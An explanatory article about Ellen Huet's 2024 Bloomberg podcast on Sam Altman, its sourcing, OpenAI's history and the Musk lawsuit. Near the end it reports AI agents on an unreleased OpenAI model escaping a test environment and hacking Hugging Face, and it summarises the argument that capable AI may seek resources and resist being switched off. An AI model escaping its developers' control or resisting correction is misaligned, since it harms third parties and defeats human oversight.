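# Foundering: The OpenAI Story, Ellen Huet's Bloomberg podcast on Sam Altman

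## The podcast season, its sources and its reception

*Foundering: The OpenAI Story* is a five-part podcast about Sam Altman, the chief executive of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI. Bloomberg released it in June 2024 as the fifth season of *Foundering*, a documentary podcast that covers one story from the technology industry each season. The host, reporter Ellen Huet, follows Altman from his first startup to the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's directors fired him and then took him back. Throughout, she asks whether the public should trust him with his power.

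Altman co-founded his first startup, Loopt, in 2005 while a student at Stanford. Loopt was a location-sharing service for mobile phones, and he ran it until its sale in 2012. One of its early backers was Y Combinator (YC), a startup accelerator that gives new companies a small investment and a few months of advice in exchange for shares. Altman led YC from 2014 to 2019. In 2015 he helped found OpenAI with Elon Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever and others. OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory that set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the range of intellectual work that people do. The work proved expensive, and in 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit company under the nonprofit. Investors in this company could earn a return only up to a limit. The nonprofit board controlled the whole structure and could dismiss the chief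 executive.

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, a year after ChatGPT had made him famous, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Huet (2024) recounts in *OpenAI Part 5* that almost all of OpenAI's nearly 800 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave. Within five days Altman had his job back. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation oversees it.

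### Ellen Huet and *Foundering*

Huet was a crime reporter at the San Francisco Chronicle and a staff writer at Forbes before she joined Bloomberg News, according to the biography accompanying Listi's (2025) podcast interview with her. Her Chronicle investigation of a case backlog at the city medical examiner's office led to the chief medical examiner's resignation. Several of her later subjects were founders selling a grand idea. Longform's *Ellen Huet* lists a 2016 article, written with Peter Waldman and Olivia Zaleski, on the vegan mayonnaise maker Hampton Creek, and a 2018 investigation of OneTaste, a company that taught what it called orgasmic meditation. She later expanded the OneTaste article into a book, *Empire of Orgasm*.

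Huet had also hosted the first season of *Foundering*, a seven-episode series from 2020 about Adam Neumann and the office-rental company WeWork. In *Selected Writing*, on her website, she credits the show's executive producer, Shawn Wen, as her co-writer on the WeWork scripts and says they worked together again on the OpenAI season. Other reporters hosted the seasons in between, on TikTok, Amazon and the antivirus entrepreneur John McAfee. According to the episode guide to Bloomberg's *Foundering*, a sixth season, about the killing of the technology executive Bob Lee, came out in April and May 2026, with Wen as the reporter.

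Huet had covered some of the OpenAI season's subjects before. Her March 2023 magazine feature, *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse* (Huet, 2023), was about people in the technology industry who expect AI to destroy humanity. It opened with Sonia Joseph, who at 14 had read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction that makes Harry a strict empiricist. Qiaochu Yuan, a former mathematics student whom Huet interviews in Part 3 of the podcast, came to the same fears through the same fan fiction.

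### The five episodes

Bloomberg released a two-minute trailer on 30 May 2024, the first two episodes a week later, and the others on successive Thursdays. The whole season lasts just under three hours. The dates and running times below come from the episode list of Bloomberg's *Foundering*.

| Episode | Title | Released | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | The Most Silicon Valley Man Alive | 6 June 2024 | 39:20 | Altman's rise and his powerful friends |
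| Part 2 | Ilya Dreams of AGI | 6 June 2024 | 35:13 | OpenAI's early years and the break with Musk |
| Part 3 | Heaven and Hell, Part 1 | 13 June 2024 | 31:38 | ChatGPT, and the hopes and fears around AI |
| Part 4 | Heaven and Hell, Part 2 | 20 June 2024 | 22:00 | Basic income and Altman's sister Annie |
| Part 5 | Beware the Ides of November | 27 June 2024 | 47:51 | The firing, the return and Altman's reliability |

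Two terms recur in the middle episodes. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Universal basic income (UBI) means regular cash payments to everyone, with no conditions on work or spending.

Bloomberg.com subscribers could listen to the whole season while the public episodes were still coming out on Thursdays. Gura repeated this offer on Bloomberg's daily podcast *Big Take*, in *New Details About Sam Altman’s Past and What They Mean for OpenAI*.

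The episodes combine Huet's narration with interviews and older recordings. She speaks in the first person and often gives her reaction to a clip. Rachel Metz, who covers AI for Bloomberg, contributed reporting to Parts 2, 3 and 5, and Shirin Ghaffary joined her for Part 5. Molly Nugent was the associate producer, Blake Maples was the audio engineer, and five story editors worked on the scripts.

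### Where the material comes from

Altman's voice is heard throughout the season, but in Parts 2 to 5 he never answers a question from Huet. Neither do Musk, Sutskever, Helen Toner (one of the directors who fired Altman) or Dario Amodei (who left OpenAI to co-found its rival Anthropic). Huet took their words from television interviews, conference appearances, a documentary film and other people's podcasts. In *The making of Sam Altman*, she told Jamali (2024) that Altman had been in the public eye for almost two decades and had travelled the world in 2023 giving many interviews, so her team could compare what he said at different times.

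Archive tape is good evidence for that kind of comparison because listeners hear Altman himself. It is weaker evidence of what he believed, and a short clip can lose its context. In 2015 Altman told an audience, half joking, that AI would probably end the world but that great companies would come first. Huet (2024) plays both halves of the remark in *OpenAI Part2*. Parts 3 and 4 include only the half about the end of the world, though Huet mentions his "funny tone" in Part 3. She also interprets the clips for listeners, who can hear them and disagree. For example, she calls Altman arrogant when he asks an audience in Munich whether OpenAI should give away a future model and then rules it out.

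The people who did give interviews to Huet or her team knew very different things. Pieter Abbeel, a robotics and AI researcher, worked at OpenAI in its first two years and gives a first-hand account of colleagues working on a couch, a bed and a kitchen counter in Brockman's apartment. He speaks as an outsider about GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI at first held back as too dangerous to release, because he had left by then to start his own company. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, explains how AI moved from programs that did one task to models that can answer questions on almost anything, a change he admits he did not see coming. Huet uses him as a source on the technology, not on Altman's conduct.

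Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, gave money to OpenAI at the start, sat on its board until early 2023 and was a director of Microsoft when it invested a billion dollars in the company. He can describe meetings that few others attended, and he has a stake in how the story comes out. He dismissed three of the directors who fired Altman, saying they had no board experience. Huet pointed out that some of them had served on other boards and went back to him. He replied that he had meant the boards of fast-growing technology companies.

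Huet (2024), in *OpenAI Part 3*, relies on people further from Altman. She talks to Yuan about how it feels to believe that the world is about to end; he gave up his doctorate and decided not to open a retirement account. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, argues that such fears distract from the harm AI is already doing. Neither offers evidence about Altman's private views. Patrick House, a neuroscientist and author, has a slightly closer connection, since OpenAI hired him in 2019 to write science fiction for the company. He wrote a novella of linked stories and does not know whether anyone there still uses it.

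Annie Altman, Sam Altman's younger sister, is the most personal of the named sources and the hardest to assess. She is estranged from her brother and describes years without stable housing. Huet (2024), in *OpenAI Part 4*, says that she looked through emails and documents, drove to many of the places where Annie had lived and met people who had lived with her. She also says that she sometimes doubted unrelated things Annie told her. Huet's checks are good evidence for Annie's account of her housing and of some of her dealings with the family, but they cannot confirm what Annie and Sam said to each other on the phone. A person close to Sam told Huet that Sam remembers one of these calls differently.

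None of these seven interviewees took part in the decision to fire Altman. For that week, Huet relies on her Bloomberg colleagues, who describe some events firsthand. Ghaffary stood outside OpenAI's offices on the Sunday after the firing and watched for Altman, and Metz recorded the press conference at which OpenAI summarized its later investigation. Elsewhere they summarize their own reporting or guess at what somebody was thinking, as Ghaffary does about Sutskever's change of heart. In the account of Musk's departure, Ashlee Vance, another colleague, who wrote a biography of Musk, infers from his close knowledge of Musk's habits that the turmoil at OpenAI "must have been quite drastic".

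Unnamed people make some of the season's sharpest claims. One former employee describes the early research as aimless, a source says Altman misreported one director's opinion to another, and somebody who knows Altman says he wants to be "world emperor". Huet told Zitron (2024), in *Sam Altman Is Dangerous To Silicon Valley*, that people with complaints had privately said speaking out was not worth the risk. Toner had said much the same in public. The fear is plausible, and a reporter who insisted on names would have missed a good deal, but listeners cannot tell how many unnamed sources there are, whether they know one another or what grudges they hold. The "world emperor" remark is an opinion whether or not its source is named. The claim that Altman misreported a director's opinion needs support from a named participant or a document before it can count as settled.

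Documents are rarer, but they are the season's most reliable source for exact wording. Huet quotes the board's announcement of the firing and Altman's 2015 blog post on the dangers of AI, and she summarizes an email in which he asked for his sister's bank statements as a condition of help. She also reads from an internal email in which Sutskever, within months of OpenAI's founding, argued for sharing less research as AGI came nearer. Huet concludes from this email that OpenAI had planned from the beginning not to share its science freely. The email proves Sutskever's opinion, but she would need the replies and some sign that the others agreed before she could show that the whole company had a plan.

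A few facts come from other publications, which Huet credits on air. She cites the Wall Street Journal when she reports that Altman went to Las Vegas on the weekend of the firing and that Brockman's wife, Anna, tearfully pleaded with Sutskever.

### What OpenAI and Altman answered

For Part 2, Huet asked OpenAI why its idea of openness had changed, and a spokesperson said that the mission was the same but the tactics had needed to change. For Part 4, she approached Altman, his brothers and their mother, Connie Gibstine. Gibstine sent a statement, which Huet later told Jamali was on behalf of the family. It said that they love Annie, have offered her money over the years and still do, and find it very hard to support a relative with mental health struggles without enabling self-destructive behaviour.

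The last reply concerned the most serious factual charge, that Altman misled directors to get Toner off the board. An OpenAI spokesperson told Huet's team that this account "significantly differs" from Altman's recollection of the conversations. Huet says OpenAI did not answer a list of questions about the matter, so listeners learn that Altman disputes the charge but don't hear his version of what he said to whom.

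In Parts 2 to 5, Huet says that she sought comment, but she never mentions asking Altman for an interview, which is a larger request. Those episodes therefore provide no evidence that he refused one.

### Reception

Most of the public discussion of the season was in interviews with Huet. She promoted the show to Bloomberg's own audience on *Big Take*. Jamali, who interviewed her for the radio show Marketplace on 9 July 2024, asked mainly about Altman's alliances, his firing and his sister, Annie. Huet told Jamali that the team had wanted a "nuanced character study" and had thought hard about how much of Annie's story to include.

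Huet had a livelier exchange with Ed Zitron, who works in public relations and is a harsh critic of the AI industry, on his podcast *Better Offline*. In the episode of 14 June 2024, he wondered how a "completely non technical, semi non technical guy" had risen so far. Huet answered that this was perhaps not the fairest description. She said that Altman is very smart and an engineer by training, and that his special skill is relationships and deals, which is arguably what a person needs to build a very large company. She was "sure" that he could build a lot of things but gave no example of anything he had programmed. Zitron called Altman non-technical again in his closing monologue. The two agreed on much else, though Huet was more careful than Zitron.

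It is hard to tell whether the OpenAI season won any prizes. The WeWork season won the audio category of the Best in Business awards, given by an association of American business journalists, and made Huet and Wen finalists for the Livingston Award. For 2024, Huet lists a silver New York Festivals Radio Award, an honorable mention for audio in the Best in Business awards and a bronze Signal Award for writing, but doesn't name the work that earned them. Apple Podcasts ratings are also a poor measure of the season's reception, because they cover *Foundering* as a whole and a listener may be rating the TikTok or Amazon season.

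Published criticism of the season is scarce. One listener, reviewing Bloomberg's *Foundering* on Apple Podcasts on 1 November 2025, found the OpenAI episodes well produced but too theatrical, and said they put conclusions ahead of the evidence and used too many unnamed or secondhand sources. The complaint about sources is fair for parts of the firing story but much less so for Altman's public statements, which make up a large share of the tape. The complaint about conclusions has some support in the trailer, which came out a week before the first episode and introduced Altman as a man dogged by allegations of being "manipulative, deceitful, and power hungry."

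## Altman's record at Loopt, Y Combinator and early OpenAI

Altman was 19 when he met Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, and 33 when he became OpenAI's chief executive. Huet (2024), in *OpenAI Part 1*, attributes his power to the close bonds he forms with powerful people in Silicon Valley, who then lend him their influence and money. Graham was the first, followed by the investor Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

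### Loopt and Altman's patrons

Loopt was one of eight startups in YC's first group, in 2005. Altman soon raised money from Sequoia, one of the best-known venture capital firms. In *Paul Graham, Founder, Y Combinator* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Social Radars, Graham recalled thinking in his first minute with Altman that this "must be what Bill Gates was like when he was 19." Graham's wife and YC co-founder, Jessica Livingston, co-hosts the podcast.

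Loopt did not do well. Altman raised $30 million for it and sold it for $43.4 million in 2012, which RocaNews' *Is Sam Altman Playing Us?* calls a meager return. In the podcast episode *Keach Hagey details Altman's trajectory*, his biographer describes Loopt as a commercial failure but says Altman impressed investors and Steve Jobs with his storytelling. Graham doubted the product, and Altman recalled in Mixergy's *Sam Altman on Y Combinator, Loopt & Work Habits* that Graham briefly tried to talk him out of it. But Graham believed in Altman, and wrote in 2008 that if someone dropped him on an island of cannibals, he would be king within five years.

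This fits Huet's thesis, since Altman's standing rose while his company struggled. But YC also had a practical reason, beyond his charm, to keep him close, because its startups depend on raising money. Graham and the podcast's hosts remember him as the person YC sent founders to for fundraising advice, even while he was running Loopt. Graham and Altman also shared an early investment in Stripe, a payments company now worth tens of billions of dollars.

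Other people who knew Altman in those years trusted him less. According to Gizmodo, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in an April 2026 New Yorker investigation that senior employees at Loopt had asked its board to fire him over a lack of transparency. They also wrote that Aaron Swartz, a programmer in the same YC group, had told friends not long before his death in 2013 that Altman could never be trusted. The technology writer John Gruber, who knew Swartz, quotes the passage in Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) and gives it significant weight. But this is a secondhand account of Swartz's opinion, and he cites no specific incident in it. The Loopt complaint is more useful evidence because former directors could confirm or deny that it happened.

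When Graham decided to retire from YC, he considered only Altman as his successor. He remembers thinking that "Sam gets whatever he wants in life," so YC could not fail if Altman's own success depended on it. Altman did not want the job at first, and Graham spent about a year persuading him.

Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, invested in the venture fund that Altman started after Loopt. Altman later made him a "part-time partner" at YC, an unpaid title with no duties. By then the two were friends who did each other favours. Graham says on The Social Radars that Thiel held about four advice sessions in a year and that Altman was planning to take Thiel's name off the website. Then critics demanded that YC drop Thiel because he was openly Republican. Graham told Altman not to set a precedent of firing someone over party politics, and Thiel's name stayed on the site.

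### The departure from Y Combinator

Altman ran YC from 2014 and was involved in OpenAI from the end of 2015. In Part 2, Huet says that some of the people running YC thought he was spread too thin, was expanding the accelerator too fast and was putting his own interests first. Citing one unnamed source, she reports that Graham flew in from Britain to ask Altman to step down. She says Graham had lost confidence in him but did not want public drama, so they kept the story quiet.

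Graham posted a different account on 30 May 2024, a week before Part 2 came out, and Huet does not mention it in the episode. He wrote that Altman had been running both YC and OpenAI for several years when OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as its chief executive. Livingston then told Altman that if he was going to work full-time on OpenAI, YC should find someone else to run it, and Altman agreed. Graham said they would have been just as happy if Altman had found another chief executive for OpenAI: "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other."

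He repeated this on his wife's podcast in March 2026 and said he regretted not telling Altman at the start that he could work only on YC. One speaker compared the YC of those years to a barefoot child who didn't get much love. So Huet's account of the complaints has support from people who deny that YC fired Altman.

Graham's memory of the sequence is less reliable. On the podcast he says that OpenAI's press release about the for-profit company prompted the talk with Altman. But YC announced on 8 March 2019 that Altman was stepping down as president, three days before OpenAI announced the company. Graham may have known of the plan in advance and, seven years later, misremembered when the press release came out.

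The New Yorker's version is closer to Huet's and has more sources. Farrow and Marantz spoke to several YC founders and partners and used material from the time. In the passages Gruber quotes, they say that by 2018 several partners had complained to Graham about Altman's behaviour. Graham and Livingston had a frank conversation with Altman, after which Graham told people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice. Farrow and Marantz also report that Graham told YC colleagues, "Sam had been lying to us all the time."

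When YC announced its new president in May 2019, a note on the blog post said Altman was becoming chairman. A few months later YC changed the note to say he had no formal position, and then deleted it. A securities filing still listed him as YC's chairman in 2021. Altman told the New Yorker he had not known about the filing until much later. He also said he had not resisted leaving, and has maintained in public and in depositions that YC never fired him.

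Graham objected to the article as soon as it appeared. He said it was false that YC had removed Altman because the partners distrusted him, and that he kept correcting the claim out of annoyance, not to defend Altman. As he remembered it, the conversation behind the "lying" quotation took place after Altman resigned. A partner told him that some of the partners had been unhappy under Altman. Graham replied that Altman had told him the opposite, so Altman was "either out of touch or lying to us." Graham added that Altman's successor had made the same mistake.

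All the accounts agree that Altman could not keep both jobs, that Graham or Livingston raised the matter with him, and that he agreed to go. None describes a formal dismissal, and Graham told the New Yorker that he and Livingston had no legal power to fire anyone and could only "apply moral pressure". The accounts disagree about the motive, and much of that disagreement depends on when Graham learned that the partners were unhappy. Distrust could have been a reason for the talk if they complained to him in 2018, as the New Yorker reports, but not if he heard about it only after Altman resigned. An email from one of those partners would settle the question, but nobody has published one. Huet's detail about the flight from Britain still comes only from her one source.

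Gruber noticed that Graham's replies denied removing Altman but did not say that he found him honest. That is a fair observation, but it is weak evidence because nobody had asked Graham that question directly. A month later, Gruber (2026) was bothered that the New Yorker investigation had quoted Graham on Altman's trustworthiness without mentioning YC's stake in OpenAI. The stake gives Graham a financial reason to avoid damaging Altman in public, though it does not make his account of the handover untrue.

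### The laboratory and the promise of openness

OpenAI had begun with about twenty researchers and no clear plan. Huet says they worked on software agents that could book flights and bots that played the video game Dota 2 against professionals. They also planned a robot butler and later built a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. Researchers programmed game bots all day and talked over lunch about saving humanity. Some meant it as praise when they compared themselves to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.

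In 2017 researchers at Google published a design for neural networks called the transformer. Huet compares older systems to a child taught to read with a tutor and flashcards, and the transformer to a child let loose in a library. She says the older systems needed examples that people had labelled, while the transformer could learn from raw text. This is slightly inaccurate, because the Google researchers trained their first transformers on pairs of translated sentences, and other language models had already learned from unlabelled text. The transformer made it practical to train much larger models on much more text. Sutskever had long believed that scale mattered more than clever new techniques, and OpenAI began to build its GPT models on the transformer. These models needed far more computing power than a laboratory funded by donations could afford.

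As the models improved, OpenAI shared less. When it was founded, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that its technology would "just be open source and usable by everyone." Anyone can read, change and pass on the code of open-source software. Years later he told an audience at a venture capital firm that the name meant "open technology made available to everyone". Huet objects that Google Search is available to everyone too. She is right that making technology available is a different promise from making it open source, since only Google can examine or alter its search engine.

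Huet's strongest document is an email about sharing less research, which Sutskever sent on 2 January 2016, about three weeks after OpenAI announced itself. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally okay to not share the science", though sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup", so at least two founders accepted the idea almost from the start. OpenAI published the email in March 2024 to answer Musk's lawsuit. The exchange does not show what Altman believed when he spoke to Levy, but people who read only his public remarks would not have guessed that his colleagues thought this way.

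OpenAI told Huet that only its tactics had changed. That fits Sutskever's email well, but it is a poor answer to the quotation from Levy's interview, because a promise to give the technology away is a promise about tactics, and outside researchers had relied on it.

OpenAI has since become slightly more open again. In August 2025 it released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. Open-weight means anyone can download the numbers a model learned in training, run it on their own machines and adapt it. OpenAI did not release the training data and keeps its flagship models closed. Pieter Abbeel's remark in Part 2 that OpenAI was "definitely not open sourcing" its work is out of date, though Huet's main point about its best models still holds.

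### The break with Musk

Musk was OpenAI's most famous backer and for a time its largest source of money. In Part 2, Huet says that he wanted to move OpenAI under Tesla, his car company, become OpenAI's chief executive and hold a majority of the equity. Brockman and Sutskever, who ran the laboratory day to day, found him reckless and difficult. They refused his terms, which meant finding another source of money, and he left in 2018.

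Huet's source for this list of demands is OpenAI, which was by then defending itself against Musk in court. The spring 2026 trial supported the outline. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that by 2017 the founders had concluded they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted control of it, and the others did not agree. The demand for equity had already suggested a for-profit, since nobody can own shares in a nonprofit.

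The trial also changed two parts of the story. Ashlee Vance says in Part 2 that Altman "was picked" to lead OpenAI, which makes it sound as if the employees chose him without his seeking the job. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) says that he and Musk had competed for it. Huet says that Musk had pledged almost a billion dollars and took his money with him when he left. Musk had given only $38 million, over several years, so OpenAI lost the promise of future funding, a serious loss for a laboratory that needed more computers every year.

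Altman told the jury that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. It was reasonable to refuse Musk on that ground, which applies equally to Altman. He had already accepted this at a Bloomberg conference in 2023. Jamali recalls that when someone there asked why people should trust him, he answered, "You shouldn't." The nonprofit board was the safeguard under OpenAI's structure at that time.

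### The capped-profit company and Microsoft

After Musk left, Altman tried and failed to raise money for the nonprofit, so OpenAI created a capped-profit company in March 2019. Altman later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that OpenAI had needed "some of the benefits of capitalism, but not too much". The new company could sell shares and give them to employees like any other company. The first investors could earn up to a hundred times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit.

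Huet calls this a "workaround" after years of promises, and says Altman doesn't sound very troubled about leaving the nonprofit model. Graham offers the best argument that the original promise was sincere. He says Altman could easily have raised money for an ordinary company in 2015, and that the nonprofit has since been a disaster for him. Graham takes this as proof that Altman had no idea how large OpenAI would become. The argument is persuasive about money, but being a nonprofit also attracted Musk's donations and gave idealistic researchers a reason to turn down better-paid work elsewhere.

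In Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer suggested a less flattering reading to Altman, that he was "an incredibly ambitious young man" who had positioned himself to build a transformative technology, even if it meant losing his post at YC. Altman replied that he had believed in what building AGI could do since before the founding. Both can be true, and Huet makes a similar point when she says it is hard to imagine a more powerful job than running the first company to build AGI.

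In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and gave it access to computing power. Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, announced the deal in a video with Altman beside him. Huet finds this remarkable because the founders had presented OpenAI as an alternative to Google and other profit-seeking giants. But Reid Hoffman, who sat on both companies' boards at the time, tells her it is naive to treat every corporation as corrupt, since companies serve customers, employ people and exist within societies.

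Huet finds this view unsurprising from a billionaire venture capitalist. Hoffman was also close to Altman, whom he introduced as "a good friend" on a podcast that Y Combinator (2018) published the year before the deal. Whatever his interests, his argument in Part 2 doesn't address whether the nonprofit board could overrule the people who had paid for the computers. That mattered because OpenAI had told the public that its duty was to humanity, and a company can treat its customers and staff well and still want a return on a billion dollars. Huet concedes that the deal may have been the most practical way to continue the mission.

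She goes too far when she says OpenAI was now "in many ways an arm of Microsoft". Microsoft's investment reached $13 billion by 2023, but OpenAI kept making its own alliances. In early 2026 it announced a $50 billion deal that made Amazon the exclusive reseller of its business platform for AI agents. Microsoft executives told the New Yorker that the plan could conflict with Microsoft's own exclusive rights, which OpenAI denies. One of them accused Altman of having "misrepresented, distorted, renegotiated, reneged on agreements". The executive is unnamed and works for the other party to the contracts. Still, the remark suggests that not everyone under Nadella shares his loyalty to Altman, which the New Yorker describes as long-standing.

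### The 2025 restructuring and *Musk v. OpenAI*

The cap lasted six years, until October 2025, when OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with one that gave investors and employees ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. The OpenAI Foundation received about 26 percent of the new company and Microsoft about 27 percent. The foundation, a nonprofit, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, so it still has formal control, but it no longer has a claim on all the profits above a limit.

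Hoffman says in Part 2 that the first employees had "no equity upside" and were working for humanity. At the 2026 trial, Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) reported that Musk had sued in March 2024 and refiled the case a few months later. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by taking gifts made for a public purpose and using them for private gain. He asked the court to remove both men, undo the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised it would remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had donated without conditions and had himself supported a for-profit subsidiary.

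On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed Musk's claims. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. They also did not rule on the claim that Microsoft had helped, or on OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted in bad faith by trying to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains.

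The verdict therefore cannot clear Altman of Huet's charge that OpenAI walked back its promises when it was convenient. It does weaken Musk's claim that he was a deceived donor, because the jury concluded that he had known about the conduct he complained of more than three years before he sued. Musk dismissed the result as a "calendar technicality" and said he would go to the federal appeals court, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested he would have a hard time there, because the date his time to sue ran out was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

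## AI risk, abundance and basic income

Parts 3 and 4, both titled "Heaven and Hell", cover the two predictions Huet heard most often around the release of ChatGPT, that AI would wipe out the human race and that it would completely change work. In both episodes Altman promises "abundance", his word for a future in which cheap energy and cheap intelligence leave nobody poor. He told a Bloomberg conference in June 2023 that it would be good to end poverty and that he personally would not stop a technology that could do it. Huet hears this as a scolding, which implies that anyone who wants to slow AI down must want to keep people poor.

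### The founding of Anthropic

In podcast clips that Huet plays in Part 3, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research, says he "really freaked out" when he first saw what GPT-2 could do. If a powerful model wanted to destroy humanity, he says, "we have basically no ability to stop it." He and six colleagues left to found Anthropic, a rival company that set out to build AI safely. Huet dates their exit to 2021, though OpenAI announced Amodei's departure in December 2020.

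Huet concludes that the group did not trust Altman to do the right thing. Her evidence is Amodei's remark that safety principles must run through a company "top to bottom", which she takes as a criticism of OpenAI. Her conclusion is a reasonable guess, since seven colleagues rarely leave together to do similar work elsewhere. But Amodei does not name Altman in the clip, and the founder of a rival company has a reason to present that company as safer.

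Anthropic's founding did not settle the insiders' worries either. In September 2026 a researcher who had worked at both companies resigned, writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic's head of alignment, whose field is making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, then put the odds of human extinction at more than one in ten, according to Shontell (2026), in *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?*

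### Yuan, Bender and the wish to be a hero

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months and spread these fears to a much wider public. Huet cites a British survey in which the share of people who saw AI as a top possible cause of human extinction more than doubled in a year.

Qiaochu Yuan had believed it for much longer. He compares the idea to a "black hole" because the closer he got, the less everything else mattered. He drifted away from old friends, who he thought did not grasp how serious the situation was. He took jobs at AI safety organisations and volunteered at workshops meant to get more young people into the field. At events, he and others would spend hours trying to persuade a single sceptic, who might end up convinced or just frightened.

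Emily Bender thinks fears of AI doom distract from present harms, such as facial recognition that works badly on women with darker skin and surveillance tools that the authorities use to over-police some communities. She also calls talk of doom a kind of hype, because a system that could destroy the world must be very powerful, and that attracts investors.

Her argument about distraction depends on the risk being tiny. If the chance of extinction were one in ten, work to prevent it would not be a distraction. Bender calls the scenarios "fantasy", but Huet doesn't ask her to defend that. The argument about hype doesn't explain why many executives with AI to sell played the danger down. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Hype is a better explanation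 for OpenAI's early years, when a small laboratory had to compete with Google for researchers.

Bender thinks the believers are sincere and see themselves as heroes. Yuan agrees, and describes a "very boyish desire to be a hero" by being clever. Patrick House, a neuroscientist and novelist whom OpenAI hired, says an apocalypse myth is a proven way to motivate people, especially in a mostly secular city like San Francisco. Huet suggests that Altman may also see himself as a hero. She plays a clip in which he says AI offers a chance that comes "only every couple of centuries" to redo the socioeconomic contract, and worries about a handful of people in San Francisco making all the decisions.

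The wish to be a hero may well explain why people join the field and why some exaggerate their own importance, but it isn't evidence either way about whether AI is dangerous.

### The case for existential risk

Part 3 covers the psychology of people who fear existential risk from AI at length but includes almost nothing about their reasons. The season comes closest to an argument in Part 2, where Ilya Sutskever compares AGI to people building a highway, who do not hate the animals in its path but do not ask their permission. Huet comments on his tone of awe and the "religious quality" of the vision, then moves on.

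The analogy rests on an argument made years earlier by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the Harry Potter story that drew Yuan in. Developers train a model by rewarding its behavior and cannot reliably check what goals it has learned, so it may learn goals they did not intend. Whatever those goals are, more resources would usually help the system achieve them, and being switched off would prevent it from doing so. A system far more capable than people might therefore compete with them for resources and resist correction, even without malice.

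Critics can object that AI systems may never have lasting goals of their own, that developers may catch the problem while the systems are still weak, or that intelligence may give a machine less power over the physical world than the argument assumes. Huet says the claim is "hotly disputed", but listeners cannot tell what the dispute is about, so the fear sounds more like faith than a reasoned conclusion.

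Huet's view of the technology makes the fear seem even stranger. In Part 2 she says, "We are still nowhere close to AGI," and describes OpenAI's best efforts as statistical models that convincingly mimic humans. She soon adds that some experts expected AGI within a few years and that Altman had suggested 2028.

Many people shared Huet's view in June 2024, but it has held up poorly. Shontell reported that by October 2026, OpenAI's newest models could solve mathematics problems that had stumped people for most of a century, which is hard to describe as mimicry. The models could also compare mortgage rates and submit the application themselves.

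That summer, AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped their test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. The hack was far from a world-ending event, but it makes the idea that AI might escape its developers' control harder to dismiss as "fantasy". Fortune (2026) reported that Altman said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses people. He has an interest in saying so, and people can still disagree about what counts as AGI, but it is no longer fair to say that AI is "nowhere close" to it.

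### Altman's statements on extinction

In Part 3, Huet asks whether Altman believes that AI might destroy humanity, and admits that it is hard to tell. She starts with his 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." She leaves out his qualification that other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. Altman was ranking AI first by how bad the worst case would be, and did not say that the worst case was likely.

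Altman made his half-joke about the end of the world and great companies a few months later, at an Airbnb conference. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) records that he also said there that if he were Barack Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. Huet plays another clip from an Airbnb conference that year, in which Altman says people fear nuclear plants more than coal plants, though coal is far deadlier. She applies this to AI and suggests that it may explain why the industry tells disaster stories. But Altman was talking about nuclear power, and his $100 billion suggestion implies that he took the dramatic risk from AI seriously.

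A 2016 New Yorker profile reported that Altman had stockpiled guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and had land in Big Sur he could fly to. He later attributed this to little boys' survival fantasies.

Huet says that Altman stopped saying AI would kill everyone after ChatGPT made him famous, and presented himself as "middle of the road". She allows that he may change his views. But people have complained to her privately that he talks out of both sides of his mouth, and she thinks he sounds moderate when it benefits him.

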